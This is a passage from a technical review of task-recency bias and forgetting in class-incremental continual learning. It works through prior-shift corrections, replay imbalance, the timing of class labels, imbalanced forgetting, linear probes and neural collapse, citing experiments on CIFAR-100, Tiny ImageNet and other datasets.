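For an old class without stored examples, $\pi_{\text{train}}$ is zero, so the formula divides by zero. If cats make up a quarter of the test, their correction factor is 25 when they were 1% of the training data and 250 when they were 0.1%. The factor grows without limit as the training frequency goes to zero. A network that had fully learned the new frequencies would give cats a probability of exactly zero, and zero times infinity is undefined. A real network gives them a small positive probability, so an infinite factor would make it classify every image as a cat or a dog, which is the opposite bias.

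Some finite constant may still work well, but it can't be calculated from the class frequencies. In the four-class example, the old classes needed a boost of 2.26 after ten steps and about 4.6 after a hundred, although the training frequencies didn't change. The constant has to be found some other way, as Mai and colleagues did with test data.

The correction can also be built into training. Balanced softmax adds $\log \pi_{\text{train}}(k)$ to each score inside the loss and leaves it out at test time, so the scores themselves do not need to reflect the class frequencies. For an absent class, the added term is minus infinity, which removes the class from the loss. This amounts to the "labels trick" in *Natural Gradient Descent for Online Continual Learning* (2026), which ignores every class missing from the current batch of images.

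### What the argument assumes

Written out, the argument that plain training produces task-recency bias has these premises:

1. The loss compares the correct class with all classes seen so far.
2. During the new task, an old class is never the correct answer.
3. What training does to the scores of new images, it also does to the scores of old ones.
4. Nothing else in training undoes the change.
5. Old classes still occur in the test.

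If all of these hold and training goes on long enough, the network will assign images of old classes to new ones.

Plain class-incremental training meets the conditions on the loss, the labels and the test by construction. Lowering an old class's output bias reduces its score equally on new and old images. Weight changes that lower its score on new images also lower it on old ones if the features are fixed and non-negative, but in practice the features change too. Dai and colleagues point out that a falling output bias therefore doesn't guarantee a falling score.

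Other parts of the training method may undo this change. Many methods use momentum, which carries part of each step into the next ones, and weight decay, which shrinks all weights towards zero. Weight decay can pull a negative output bias back up. But it also shrinks the weights of old classes, which no longer receive updates in their favour, and Masana and colleagues specifically identify it as worsening the bias towards new classes. The net effect of weight decay therefore depends on the network.

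A more serious limit is that the argument gives the direction of the change but little information about its size. If the network initially scores a cat image 8 points higher for "cat" than for "cow", a 4.6-point lead for the new classes does not change the answer. In the worked example, the lead grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, and changes in the output biases alone would take about 3,000 steps to produce a lead of 8. Real networks forget far sooner because their weights and features also change.

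The argument applies whenever some classes stop being the correct answer during training but remain in the test, even if no class is new. If the argument is right, similar biases should appear when the label frequencies change among existing classes.

### Networks that already know every class

The simplest case is a network that has already learned all the classes and is then trained further on only some of them. In experiments by Mai and colleagues, such a network favoured the classes in the further training over the absent ones, but it could still tell the absent classes apart. With standard gradient descent, this pattern held across learning rates and amounts of weight decay. With Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, poorly chosen settings did further damage.

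Zheng and colleagues removed three of the ten classes from CIFAR-10 and continued training a network on the other seven. The output biases of the missing classes fell well below those of the other classes. The same happened in a second network, which they trained from scratch on the seven classes but gave ten output units. That network had never learned the missing classes and so could not have forgotten them, which means its low output biases came purely from the missing labels.

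They also tested how much changing an output bias alone can affect accuracy. Subtracting 15 from the output bias of a single class reduced accuracy on that class from 93.20% to zero, while accuracy on the other nine classes rose slightly, from 95.53% to 96.14%. This shift is much larger than those Lin and colleagues measured, so the result shows a possible effect rather than a typical one.

### Old classes that return

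In many realistic data streams, old classes reappear from time to time. The derivation predicts that this helps a great deal, because the score of a class that has become improbable rises sharply when that class is the correct answer again. In the example with four classes, three steps on cats and dogs undo ten steps on cows and horses. But the derivation also predicts that the bias will return as soon as the class stops appearing.

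*Incremental Learning with Repetition via Pseudo-Feature Projection* (2025) reports both a strong bias and a pattern that fits this account. Networks forgot classes roughly in proportion to how long ago they had last seen them, and accuracy dropped sharply after each task. Freezing the output weights of absent classes removed much of the bias. (That the same measure did so little for Masana and colleagues may be because there the old classes never came back, so the network had no chance to bring their weights back into line with the changing features.)

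In another experiment in the same paper, some classes returned more often than others, but the images within each task were balanced. This had little effect on average accuracy. A class's frequency in recent training therefore seems to matter, rather than its share of the whole stream. A prior-shift correction based on total counts would not account for how recently each class appeared.

### Domains with different class proportions

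Domain-incremental learning keeps the same labels, but they may not stay equally common. Suppose the second task of the even-or-odd problem contains 90% even digits. At equal scores, the average gradient raises the score for "even" by 0.4 and lowers the score for "odd" by 0.4. If only the output biases can change, they stop when "even" is ahead by $\log 9 \approx 2.2$, where the network gives it a probability of 90%. The network then tends to classify odd digits from the first task as even. This shift has a limit, unlike the drift of an absent class, and the prior-shift formula can correct it.

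Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied this setting with pretrained networks in *Addressing Imbalanced Domain-Incremental Learning through Dual-Balance Collaborative Experts*. They distinguish changes between domains in how common each class is, $p(y)$, from changes in what its images look like, $p(x \mid y)$. For example, pictures of traffic signs are much rarer when driving in extreme weather than in normal conditions, which is a change in $p(y)$. Most research on domain-incremental learning considers only changes in $p(x \mid y)$.

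Within a single domain, networks tended to mistake rare classes for common ones, as expected under prior shift. Li and colleagues then tracked accuracy on the first of DomainNet's six domains while the network learned the other five. With L2P, which shares its trainable parts across domains, accuracy fell on classes that were common in the first domain and rose on classes that were rare there. With S-iPrompts, which trains separate parts for each domain, accuracy fell less on the common classes and did not rise on the rare ones.

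These results show that classes can fare very differently even when the set of labels never changes, but they are weaker evidence about output biases. The network has seen few examples of a rare class and may not have learned it well, and Li and colleagues attribute the class's low accuracy to this underfitting. L2P also adds a new set of output units for each domain and ignores which set an answer comes from, so a preference for the most recent units would do no harm as long as the label is right.

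The prior-shift formula also assumes that the images of each class look the same in training and testing, which is not true when the domain changes. Correcting for class frequencies can therefore fix only the error that comes from $p(y)$.

### A bias in the number of labels

The workshop paper *Multi-Label Cardinality-Incremental Learning* (Farthofer and Masana, 2026) describes a case that looks quite unlike class-incremental learning, because every class is present from the first task on. The networks must identify all the defect patterns on maps of silicon wafers, each of which shows up to four of eight possible patterns. The first task contains wafers with no pattern or one, and the next three tasks contain wafers with two, three and four patterns, respectively.

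Networks trained without stored examples became biased towards predicting the number of patterns per wafer seen in the latest task. After the fourth task, they predicted too many patterns on wafers that had few. Farthofer and Masana call this cardinality bias and regard it as a new form of task-recency bias. Adding 100 stored wafers per class from the first task reduced it considerably.

They found it surprising, because the network decides on each pattern separately and the answers need not add up to one. The gradient offers a simple explanation. For a separate yes-or-no decision with ordinary cross-entropy, it is again predicted probability minus label, so each output bias settles where the average probability matches the share of wafers that have the pattern. When every wafer has exactly $t$ of the eight patterns, that share is $t/8$ on average. It is at most 12.5% in the first task and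 50% in the last, so all eight outputs learn to say yes more often. (The loss in these experiments weights easy negatives less, which changes the size of the gradients but not their sign.)

Their results on MS COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, fit this explanation. After training only on the first task, where each photograph had at most one kind of object, the network found 36% of the objects in the full test, and 53% of its labels were right. After plain training on all tasks, it found 89%, but only 30% of its labels were right. With joint training, it found 78%, and 66% of its labels were right. The network predicted too few objects after training on simple scenes and too many after training on crowded ones. It still recognised the individual classes fairly well, probably because they kept reappearing.

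Changing label frequencies can therefore cause this kind of bias without any new classes. New classes are the extreme case because the frequency of every old class drops to zero at once, so the old classes' scores keep drifting down with no end point, and the frequencies can't be used to correct them. A domain-incremental task with no odd digits would lower the score for "odd" in the same way. With new classes, the network must also tell cows from cats without ever having trained on the two together, which no adjustment for class frequencies can teach it to do.

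## Why stored examples do not remove the bias

Replay makes old classes the correct answer for some training examples, so their scores do not drift indefinitely, but the bias persists. In *Online Continual Learning via Logit Adjusted Softmax*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained networks on CIFAR-100 in ten tasks, with a single pass through the data. The final network should have chosen one of the ten newest classes 10% of the time. It did so 100% of the time without stored images and still about 38% of the time with them. *Bypassing Logits Bias in Online Class-Incremental Learning with a Generative Framework* (2022) reports a similar bias in the average scores on CIFAR-10.

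The proposed explanations predict different results. If the bias arises because each old class has fewer training images than each new one, equal class frequencies should remove it, and old classes with equally many stored images should be affected about equally. If the network memorises its few stored images, old classes should still lose accuracy when the frequencies are equal. If timing matters, classes learned long ago should do worse than recent ones with the same number of stored images. If particular old classes conflict with particular new ones, accuracy should differ greatly even among classes of the same age.

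### Class imbalance

Suppose we store 20 images of each old class in CIFAR-100 and have all 500 of each new one. If the network trains on these images in random order, it sees each new class 25 times as often as each old one. By the prior-shift formula, this raises the score of each new class by $\log 25 \approx 3.2$ relative to each old one. If "cat" is an old class and "cow" a new one, a network that would otherwise have given a cat image odds of 19 to 1 for "cat" over "cow" now gives it odds of 0.76 to 1 and predicts "cow".

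In *Large Scale Incremental Learning*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2019) attributed the bias to this imbalance and added that it does more harm when there are many classes. A tilt of 3.2 doesn't change the prediction if the right class is 10 points ahead. But with a thousand classes, several breeds of dog are likely to be spread across different tasks, and their scores are often close, so the same tilt can change the prediction.

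With a fixed total store, such as the 2,000 images that Wu and colleagues kept, the imbalance also grows with every task. Chen and Chang (*Dynamic Residual Classifier for Class Incremental Learning*, 2023) call the imbalance "dynamic" for this reason. They also tested a constant 20 stored images per class, where the imbalance factor stays at 25.

But the factor of 25 holds only if the network draws its batches at random from all available images. Many methods instead fill a fixed share $\alpha$ of each batch with stored images. With $n_{\text{old}}$ old classes and $n_{\text{new}}$ new ones, a new class then appears more often than an old one by a factor of

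$$\frac{(1-\alpha)\,/\,n_{\text{new}}}{\alpha\,/\,n_{\text{old}}}$$

The size of the store does not enter into it. For CIFAR-100 in ten tasks, the factors (and their logarithms) are:

| How the network draws its batches | Second task | Tenth task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At random, 2,000 stored images in total | 2.5 (0.9) | 22.5 (3.1) |
| At random, 20 stored images per class | 25 (3.2) | 25 (3.2) |
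| Half new images, half stored images | 1 (0) | 9 (2.2) |
| Equally from every class | 1 (0) | 1 (0) |

Huang and colleagues used 32 new and 32 stored images per batch, so their networks finished with a factor of about 9. To test whether class frequencies cause the bias, they corrected for them during training with a form of balanced softmax that used each class's frequency in the latest batch only. This removed the excess of predictions for the newest classes. With 2,000 stored images, final accuracy rose from 19.4% to 27.0%. It rose only to 22.1% with frequencies computed over all the current and stored data, and to 20.6% with random frequencies.

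This is good evidence that class frequencies matter, but it doesn't show that imbalance causes the bias. A batch with 32 stored images is missing about 63 of the 90 old classes on average, and a class with a frequency of zero drops out of the loss. The correction therefore also stops training from lowering the scores of absent classes, which would help just as much if the bias came from when classes appear rather than how often. That may be why frequencies from the latest batch gave better results than overall frequencies.

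The effect of a larger store is also hard to interpret. *Forget Forgetting* (2025) reports that forgetting falls sharply once the store is large enough, and that the difficulty then shifts to learning the new classes. Forgetting could fall because the imbalance between old and new classes is smaller, or because a larger store is harder to memorise.

### Balanced batches and memorised images

Networks still lose accuracy on old classes when all classes have equal weight in the loss. In the replay experiments by van de Ven and colleagues, each digit had a tenth of the weight during the last task of Split MNIST, but accuracy ended 9.4 points below that of joint training.

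Showing the network every class equally often means repeating the stored images of old classes more. If the store has 20 images of an old class and the network sees that class as often as a new one with 500, each stored image appears 25 times as often as each new one. The network soon memorizes the stored images and gives their correct classes a probability near 1. The gradient, predicted probability minus label, is then close to zero, so the stored images barely raise the old classes' scores any more. The output biases can settle in this state because the average predicted probabilities match the class frequencies on the training images. This match need not hold for the old-class images that the network no longer sees.

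Verwimp, De Lange and Tuytelaars (2021), in *Rehearsal revealed*, observed this memorisation with batches of 10 new and 10 stored images. For one dataset, Mini-ImageNet, they used tasks of five classes and stored 100 images per task. During the second task there are as many old classes as new ones, so the batches are balanced. Averaged over 100 runs, the loss on the stored images from the first task still ended near zero, while the loss on test images from that task rose.

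They traced the path of the weights to see why. At the start of a new task, the loss is high on new images and almost zero on stored ones, so the new images determine nearly all of each weight update. The weights move quickly towards values that suit the new task until the loss on the stored images has risen enough to counter this movement. From then on, the weights follow the edge of the region where the stored images have a low loss. Near that edge, a low loss on the stored images is a poor sign of a low loss on the rest of their class.

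If this is right, a few more training steps on stored images alone should move the network away from the edge. Verwimp and colleagues tried up to 20 such steps at the end of each task. With 100 stored images in total, accuracy rose from 72.9% to 82.3% on MNIST and from 25.7% to 29.8% on Mini-ImageNet, but only from 46.7% to 47.4% on CIFAR-10. With 1,000 stored images, the gain on MNIST was only 1.6 points, which is consistent with this explanation because a larger store should be harder to memorise. However, training without new data also makes the old classes more frequent, which may account for some of the improvement.

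Memorisation doesn't necessarily cause a bias towards new classes, either. A higher loss on old test images could also mean that the network confuses old classes with one another. *Online Continual Learning in Image Classification* (2021) treats the two problems as separate effects of class imbalance, which lowers the scores of old classes and also leaves them without a clear pattern of their own in the features.

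### When a class was last the right answer

Ma and Zhu (2026), in *Temporal Imbalance of Positive and Negative Supervision in Class-Incremental Learning*, argue that imbalance within the current task does not fully explain the bias. Suppose a network learns cats in the first task and dogs in the second, and then trains on cows with 20 stored images each of cats and dogs. Cats and dogs are equally common during the third task. But when that task starts, the network has just seen hundreds of dogs, whereas it saw most of its cat images a whole task earlier, and nearly every image since then has pushed the score for "cat" down.

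To measure this, they go through the training images in order and record for each class $k$ whether image $n$ belongs to it ($a_k[n] = +1$) or not ($a_k[n] = -1$). After $N$ images, the class's "temporal positive supervision strength" is

$$Q_k[N] = \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} \lambda^{N-n}\, a_k[n], \qquad 0 < \lambda < 1$$

so older images count for less. For example, take the sequence cat, cat, dog, dog with $\lambda = 0.5$. For cats, $Q$ is $0.0625 + 0.125 - 0.25 - 0.5 = -0.5625$, and for dogs it is $+0.5625$, although there are two of each.

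Their theorem generalises the example. Suppose classes A and B have the same total number of images, and at every point in training the network has seen at least as many images of A as of B. Then $Q_A \le Q_B$ at the end, for any weighting in which older images never count for more than recent ones. The proof pairs the first image of A with the first of B, the second with the second, and so on. In each pair, the image of A came no later than the image of B, so it counts for no more.

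However, the theorem is about $Q$, which is only a tally of labels, so a low $Q$ for a class does not guarantee that the network will give that class low scores. The tally also treats every image of another class as an equal push downwards, whereas the actual push weakens as the network assigns the class a lower probability.

So the idea needs evidence from networks. If training has lowered the scores of an early class, the network should still assign only the clearest images of that class to it. Its recall (the share of its images that the network assigns to it) should be low, and its precision (the share of images assigned to it that really belong to it) should be high. Ma and Zhu found this pattern in several existing methods, among old classes with equal numbers of stored images. Imbalance within the last task can't explain it, because those classes were equally common there. Worse features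 alone can't easily explain it either, since they would tend to lower precision as well. But the first classes have also been through the most tasks, so the pattern could reflect all the changes to their scores during those tasks rather than the timing of their images.

#### The Temporal-Adjusted Loss

Ma and Zhu's remedy weakens the push on classes that have lacked recent images. For an image of class $y$, the loss is

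$$L = -\log \frac{e^{z_y}}{e^{z_y} + \alpha \sum_{k \neq y} w_k\, e^{z_k}}, \qquad w_k = \left(\frac{Q_k}{Q_{\max}}\right)^r$$

Here $Q_{\max} = \lambda/(1-\lambda)$ is the limit that $Q$ approaches if every image belongs to the class, and $r$ sets how sharply the weights differ. The same $w_k$ also weakens the negative terms in $Q$, which keeps $Q$ from falling below zero. A class with $Q_k = 0$ drops out of the sum. The scaling constant $\alpha$, which is unrelated to the share of stored images above, depends on $r$ and the number of classes $C$. It is chosen so that $\alpha w_k = 1$ when the classes are equally common and evenly mixed, which makes the loss ordinary cross-entropy. For $r = 1$, $\alpha = 2C - 1$.

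The new loss improved all five existing methods it was tested with, using 20 stored images per class. Final accuracy after ten tasks rose by 1.2 to 3.5 points on CIFAR-100 and by 1.3 to 8.4 points on ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes. The largest gain was for iCaRL, which rose from 24.4% to 32.8% on ImageNet-100. Because iCaRL classifies images by comparing their features with class averages, the loss must have improved the features and not just the scores. With plain replay and 2,000 stored images on CIFAR-100, the best setting raised accuracy from 42.4% to 47.6%. Too large an $r$ reduced accuracy, to at most 38.9% at $r = 5$, because the loss then held back the new classes too much.

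These gains do not show that timing is the cause. For $r = 1$, a class that makes up a steady share $p$ of the training images ends up with

$$\frac{Q_k}{Q_{\max}} = \frac{p}{2-p}$$

which is almost proportional to $p$. In the last CIFAR-100 task, with 500 images of each new class and 20 of each old one, $\alpha w_k$ settles at about 7.6 for new classes and 0.29 for old ones. The ratio is 26, almost the same as the factor of 25 between their frequencies. The loss therefore acts much like a correction for class imbalance, and one would expect it to help even if timing made no difference.

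$Q$ also depends mainly on recent batches. Ma and Zhu set $\lambda$ to 0.995 and update $Q$ once per batch of 128 images, so an image's influence on $Q$ halves at least every 138 batches, or 2.6 passes through the data of that last task. Networks often train for far longer (Wu and colleagues made 250 passes per task on CIFAR-100). By the end of such long training, two old classes with equally many stored images have almost the same $Q$, however long ago the network learned them, so the loss can treat them differently only near the start of each task.

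Ma and Zhu saw small gains from the loss even where timing should not matter. In ordinary training on ten randomly chosen CIFAR-100 classes, with equal numbers of images per class shown in random order, the loss reached 87.4% accuracy with batches of 64, against 85.6% for cross-entropy. They suggest that chance differences in the order of the images may matter even there. The loss might instead help for some other reason.

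A cleaner test would assign classes to tasks at random, keep their frequencies equal in every batch, and compare early and late classes after a long final task.

### Unequal forgetting among classes of the same age

In 2024, Xu, Meng and colleagues reported in *Defying Imbalanced Forgetting in Class Incremental Learning* that some classes from an old task can later lose much more accuracy than others, even when they start with similar accuracies. Their networks learned 50 classes of CIFAR-100 first and the other 50 in smaller groups, with 20 stored images per old class.

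Xu and colleagues suspected that a network forgets an old class more when it learns a similar new one. For example, a network that knows "male" and "dog" and then learns "female" should forget "male" more than "dog". They measured similarity by the average score the network gave an old class on images of the later classes, before it had trained on them. Across twelve networks, this measure had a correlation of about 0.6 with forgetting.

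This result is consistent with class imbalance as the underlying cause, and Xu and colleagues attribute the conflicts to it. A bias of 3.2 points towards every new class does the most harm to old classes that are easily confused with a new one, so the same imbalance can harm some old classes much more than others.

*Understanding Imbalanced Forgetting in Rehearsal-Based Class-Incremental Learning* (Tamajo, Dasmahapatra and Attar, 2026) ruled out that possibility in part of a much larger study. The study covered 1,200 training steps on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet (200 classes), with different class orders and with 8%, 20% or 40% of each old class stored. Half of each batch consisted of stored images. The second step always had as many old classes as new ones, so all classes were equally common, and all old classes came from the same task. Neither frequency nor age can explain differences between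 old classes in that step.

Some classes were forgotten much more than others. Tamajo and colleagues define forgetting as the share of a class's original accuracy that it has lost, so a fall from 80% to 40% counts as 0.5. After the second step, the gap between the most and least forgotten class averaged 0.59 on CIFAR-100 and 0.70 on Tiny ImageNet. The gap between the more forgotten half of the classes and the less forgotten half was 0.25 on CIFAR-100 and 0.28 on Tiny ImageNet. Because the classes are split by how much they were forgotten, chance alone would produce some gap between the halves, but probably only about 0.1 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 test images per class.

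### Three sources of interference

To find out what sets the forgotten classes apart, Tamajo and colleagues looked at the gradients during training. Let $g_c$ be the gradient of the loss on all the original training images of an old class $c$. Following it downhill would be the best way to preserve the class, but the network has only the stored images. For any other vector $v$ that contributes to the training gradient, they define its interference with class $c$ as

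$$I_c(v) = -\frac{v \cdot g_c}{\lVert g_c \rVert}$$

This is positive if a small step against $v$ raises the loss on the class. They add up the interference over the whole training step from three sources:

- The self-induced coefficient (SIC) uses the difference between the gradient on the class's stored images and $g_c$.
- The cross-class coefficient (CIC) uses the same differences for all the other old classes.
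- The new-dataset coefficient (NIC) uses the gradient on the new images, restricted to the part of the output layer that computes the score of class $c$.

SIC is closely related to memorisation. Suppose $g_c$, the gradient from the full data, is $(3, 4)$, but the network has nearly memorised the stored images, so their gradient is only $(0.6, 0.8)$. The difference is $(-2.4, -3.2)$, which gives an interference of 4. The gradient from the stored images points in the same direction as $g_c$ but is only a fifth as large.

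The table shows how well each coefficient ranked the old classes by forgetting, measured by average rank correlation (1 is a perfect ranking). The ranges cover the second and third steps, and the figures in brackets control for the other two coefficients.

| Coefficient | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SIC | 0.86–0.88 (0.73–0.78) | 0.56–0.68 (0.54–0.61) |
| NIC | 0.65–0.75 (0.22–0.30) | 0.46–0.53 (0.13–0.20) |
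| CIC | 0.19–0.20 (0.10–0.12) | 0.36–0.40 (0.36–0.37) |
| All three in a linear model | 0.88–0.91 | 0.72–0.77 |

By comparison, the similarity measure of Xu and colleagues reached only 0.25 in the third steps on Tiny ImageNet.

SIC predicts forgetting best, but it may partly be a result of forgetting. When a network forgets a class, the loss on that class's original images rises and $g_c$ usually grows, while the gradient on the memorised images stays small. That alone makes SIC larger. However, the coefficients predict forgetting almost as well when computed from only the early part of the training step, so SIC is at least an early sign of forgetting. Tamajo and colleagues acknowledge that good predictions don't establish a cause. They computed gradients only for the output layer, because the full network would have taken too long, so the coefficients could miss damage that starts in the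 features.

Tamajo and colleagues repeated the same training step with different new classes, keeping the starting network, stored images and random seed fixed. An old class tended to have a higher SIC in the runs where the new classes interfered more with it, with average correlations between 0.40 and 0.76. Because only the new classes changed, the choice of new classes must affect how well the same stored images represent an old class.

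This makes it difficult to protect the vulnerable classes in advance. Storing more images of classes with a high SIC might help, but the images have to be selected before the next classes are known. Computing SIC also requires the full training data of the old classes, which is no longer available.

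## Faults in the output layer and loss of features

When a network misclassifies a cat as a cow, its accuracy doesn't show whether it has lost the features that distinguish the two or still has them but computes the wrong scores from them.

The usual test for loss of features is a linear probe, a new linear classifier that replaces the output layer and is trained on the frozen features of labelled images from all classes. If the probe classifies images of the old classes well, the features still separate those classes.

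Let $A_{ij}$ be the network's accuracy on task $j$ after it has trained on task $i$, and $A^*_{ij}$ the accuracy of a probe at the same point. The total loss of accuracy on task $j$ splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{A_{jj} - A_{ij}}_{\text{total}} \;=\; \underbrace{A^*_{jj} - A^*_{ij}}_{\text{feature forgetting}} \;+\; \text{output forgetting}$$

Suppose the network's accuracy on the first task falls from 80% to 20%, while the probe's falls from 82% to 70%. Of the 60 points lost, 12 are feature forgetting and 48 are output forgetting. (Lanzillotta and colleagues call the probe's loss "deep" forgetting and the network's total loss "shallow" forgetting, so their shallow figures include damage to the features.)

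### Retraining the output layer on all the data

Wu and colleagues ran this kind of test in 2019. Their network learned CIFAR-100 in five steps of 20 classes, with 2,000 stored images and a penalty for changing its old outputs. After each step, they froze the features and retrained the output layer on all training images of the old and new classes. Final accuracy on the 100 classes improved by 20% but was still lower than that of a network trained on all the classes at once. They attributed the remaining gap to the features.

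The experiment helps diagnose the problem but can't be used to fix it, because it uses data that a real learner no longer has. In the last step the store held 25 images of each old class, while the output layer was retrained on all 500. Retraining on that much data can remove the layer's preference for new classes, but it can also improve how well the layer tells cats from cows, since it has a full set of images of both. The 20% is therefore better read as an upper limit on what correcting the bias could achieve with those features.

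A probe can also make features look better preserved than they are. Features learned from one set of photographs are often useful for another, so a probe may do fairly well on classes the network has never trained on. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) repeats an experiment by Hess and colleagues that measures this baseline. A network learned CIFAR-100 one task at a time without stored images, and probes measured how well its features separated the classes of the fifth task. Once training moved on to later tasks, probe accuracy quickly fell back to its level from before the fifth task. The network had lost what it learned from that task, and the remaining accuracy came from general features.

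Features can change a great deal without losing information. If later training merely rotates them, the old output layer fails, but a linear map can reverse the rotation. Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost or Hidden?*, looked for such changes with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the features as a long list of numbers, most of them zero. Each number tends to respond to one recurring visual pattern. After further training, many of the patterns active on old images seemed to have disappeared. A linear map from the new features back to the old ones restored a large share of these patterns, though this share fell somewhat as more tasks followed.

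The tests were all task-incremental, so the model never had to choose between old and new classes when classifying an image. The standard for calling a pattern "lost" is also lenient, since a pattern counts as decodable if a classifier can predict it with any success.

### Neural collapse

Lanzillotta and colleagues try to explain why features outlast predictions. They start from neural collapse, a regularity that Papyan and colleagues described in 2020. If training continues after the loss has practically reached zero, the features of all training images in a class converge to the class mean. The means also spread out until they are equally far from their common centre and from one another. With three classes they form an equilateral triangle, and with $K$ classes the cosine of the angle between any two is $-1/(K-1)$. The output weights of each class also align with its mean.

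The means of ten classes then span only nine dimensions of a feature space that may have hundreds. Lanzillotta and colleagues call these nine dimensions the active subspace, $S$. The output layer responds only to differences within $S$.

To test whether neural collapse occurs in sequential training, researchers split each of three image datasets into ten tasks. The datasets were CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and CUB200, which has about 12,000 photographs of 200 bird species. Some networks were trained from scratch and others were pretrained on ImageNet. Each batch was divided equally among all tasks, old and new, so when stored images were used, old classes appeared as often as new ones. Neural collapse appeared in the class-incremental, domain-incremental and task-incremental settings.

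### What happens to absent and rare classes

The pattern breaks down for classes that are too rare in the training data. Below a critical frequency, their features shrink towards the origin and their output weights become alike, an effect called minority collapse. In class-incremental learning without stored images, every old class falls below that frequency. Lanzillotta and colleagues found that balanced batches prevented minority collapse.

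They also propose that a network treats images of absent classes like images of classes it never learned. To test this on CIFAR-100, they measured how much of each class mean lay within $S$. Shortly after each task change, that part fell almost to zero for the old classes, which made them indistinguishable from classes not yet introduced. On average, then, the features of old images retain almost nothing in the directions that the output layer uses, although a probe can still find differences in the other directions.

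Those differences don't last forever. Once training has converged, gradient updates act only within $S$, and weight decay gradually shrinks everything outside it. For learning rate $\eta$ and weight decay $\lambda$, the mean of an absent class shrinks as

$$\mu_c(t) = (1 - \eta\lambda)^{\,t - t_0}\,\mu_c(t_0)$$

where $t_0$ is the step at which training converged. With the settings for CIFAR-100 ($\eta = 0.1$, $\lambda = 0.0001$), a task of about 15,600 steps would shorten the mean by only 14%. Weight decay alone would therefore take several tasks to erase much.

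To express how well two classes remain separable, Lanzillotta and colleagues use a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared distance between the class means divided by the total variance of the two classes:

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2}{\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2)}$$

If the means are 4 apart and each class has a total variance of 2, the ratio is $16/4 = 4$. A high ratio guarantees that a linear classifier can separate the classes. For two absent classes, they prove that it behaves like

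$$\left(\frac{\beta_t}{(1-\eta\lambda)^{2(t-t_0)}} + 1\right)^{-1}$$

up to constant factors, where $\beta_t$ is the squared length of the class means in the current training data. Separability should therefore fall as $\beta_t$ grows. It does grow when new classes arrive, because their output weights start out much shorter than those of the old classes. But when Lanzillotta and colleagues gave the new weights the same length as the old ones, $\beta_t$ stopped growing and forgetting hardly changed. The formula may have the right ingredients and still say little about how much a real network forgets.

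### Why a small memory protects features better than predictions

Stored images bring the old classes back into the loss. Lanzillotta and colleagues model the features of an old class as a mixture, in which a share $\pi$ behaves like a class in the training data and the rest like an absent class. The share rises from 0 with no stored images to 1 when all images are stored. Their theorem then implies that, in the long run,

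$$\text{SNR} \text{ is of the order of } \left(\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\right)^2$$

So any memory at all keeps two old classes separable to some degree, however long training continues. The degree may be small, since a $\pi$ of 0.5 gives 1 but a $\pi$ of 0.1 gives only 0.012. The theory does not determine which $\pi$ a given memory produces.

A different problem arises in the output layer when a class has only a few stored images. Their features collapse even more tightly onto their mean, so they give the output layer no information about how the class varies. Suppose the stored cats all have features $(1, 0)$ and the stored dogs $(-1, 0)$. Let the difference between the cat score and the dog score be $x + ay$ for an image with features $(x, y)$. Since $y$ is zero for every stored image, $a$ has no effect on the training loss and could be anything. A cat from the test set might have features $(1,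 2)$. With $a = 0$ the difference is 1 and the prediction is "cat", but with $a = -1$ the difference is $-1$ and the prediction is "dog". The classes are still separable, but the stored images don't determine where the boundary should go.

The stored images also give inaccurate class means. Their features end up farther from the centre than those of other images of the same old classes, so the mean vector is too long. To see how much each error matters, Lanzillotta and colleagues built classifiers for Tiny ImageNet directly from class means and covariances (which describe how features vary within a class). Accuracy dropped sharply when they ignored the covariance, and dropped further when they also took the means from the stored images. When they estimated both the means and the covariance from the stored images, the classifier did worse than the network's own output layer.

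Output forgetting was above zero at nearly every memory size tested, and vanished only when the network stored close to 100% of the old images. The batches were balanced, so unequal class frequencies can't be the reason. The under-determined output layer is a plausible cause, but it does not explain why errors would favour new classes. The overlong means might help explain that, since a test image whose features are nearer the centre than those of the stored images would get a lower score for its own class.

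Their data include exceptions to the other half of their claim, that a small memory is enough to protect the features. When they reduced the features to ten dimensions, storing 5% of the old images (25 per class in CIFAR-100) still left 26 points of feature forgetting in class-incremental learning. The gap between probe and network remained even though this experiment also broke the regular spacing of the class means, so the gap doesn't depend on that spacing.

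The theory describes converged networks, but much forgetting happens in the first steps of a new task. Lanzillotta and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that real features under replay may not follow their simple mixture.

### Domain-incremental learning loses features too

In experiments by Lanzillotta and colleagues, domain-incremental networks also lost features and had a faulty output layer, so new classes can't be the only cause of these problems. With untrained starting weights, feature forgetting reached levels similar to those in class-incremental learning, and the output layer did clearly worse than a probe. The gap between the output layer and the probe was much smaller in task-incremental learning, where each task has its own outputs.

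The experiment with ten features is the one for which they publish exact figures. The last column is the difference between the other two:

| Setting | Total loss (points) | Feature forgetting | Output forgetting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Class-incremental | 52.3 | 26.2 | 26.1 |
| Domain-incremental | 46.4 | 35.1 | 11.3 |
| Task-incremental | 18.5 | 14.9 | 3.6 |

The domain-incremental network lost more in its features than the class-incremental one did, which is a serious objection to blaming forgetting on new classes. Its 11 points of output forgetting also can't come from a preference for the newest classes, because all tasks share the same outputs. Some of the output forgetting in class-incremental learning presumably has the same cause.

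But the table also shows that the disadvantage of class-incremental learning came from output forgetting, which was 15 points higher and more than offset the better features. Those 15 points could include both task-recency bias and trouble comparing classes from different tasks.

The figures for feature forgetting are hard to compare across settings because each domain-incremental label covered one unrelated class from each of the four tasks. Bears and bicycles might share a label, for example. A probe then has to put both on the same side of a boundary, which may be difficult with ten features even if the network still distinguishes bears from bicycles. The 35-point figure may therefore overstate what the features lost.

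### Which layers change

Two studies of image segmentation, where a network labels every pixel, suggest that new classes and new domains disturb different parts of a network. Both use a form of stitching. One study passes an image through the first $n$ layers of the network after it has learned the new task, then through the remaining layers of a copy saved before that task. If this hybrid still does well on the old task, the first $n$ layers haven't changed in any way that matters for the old task.

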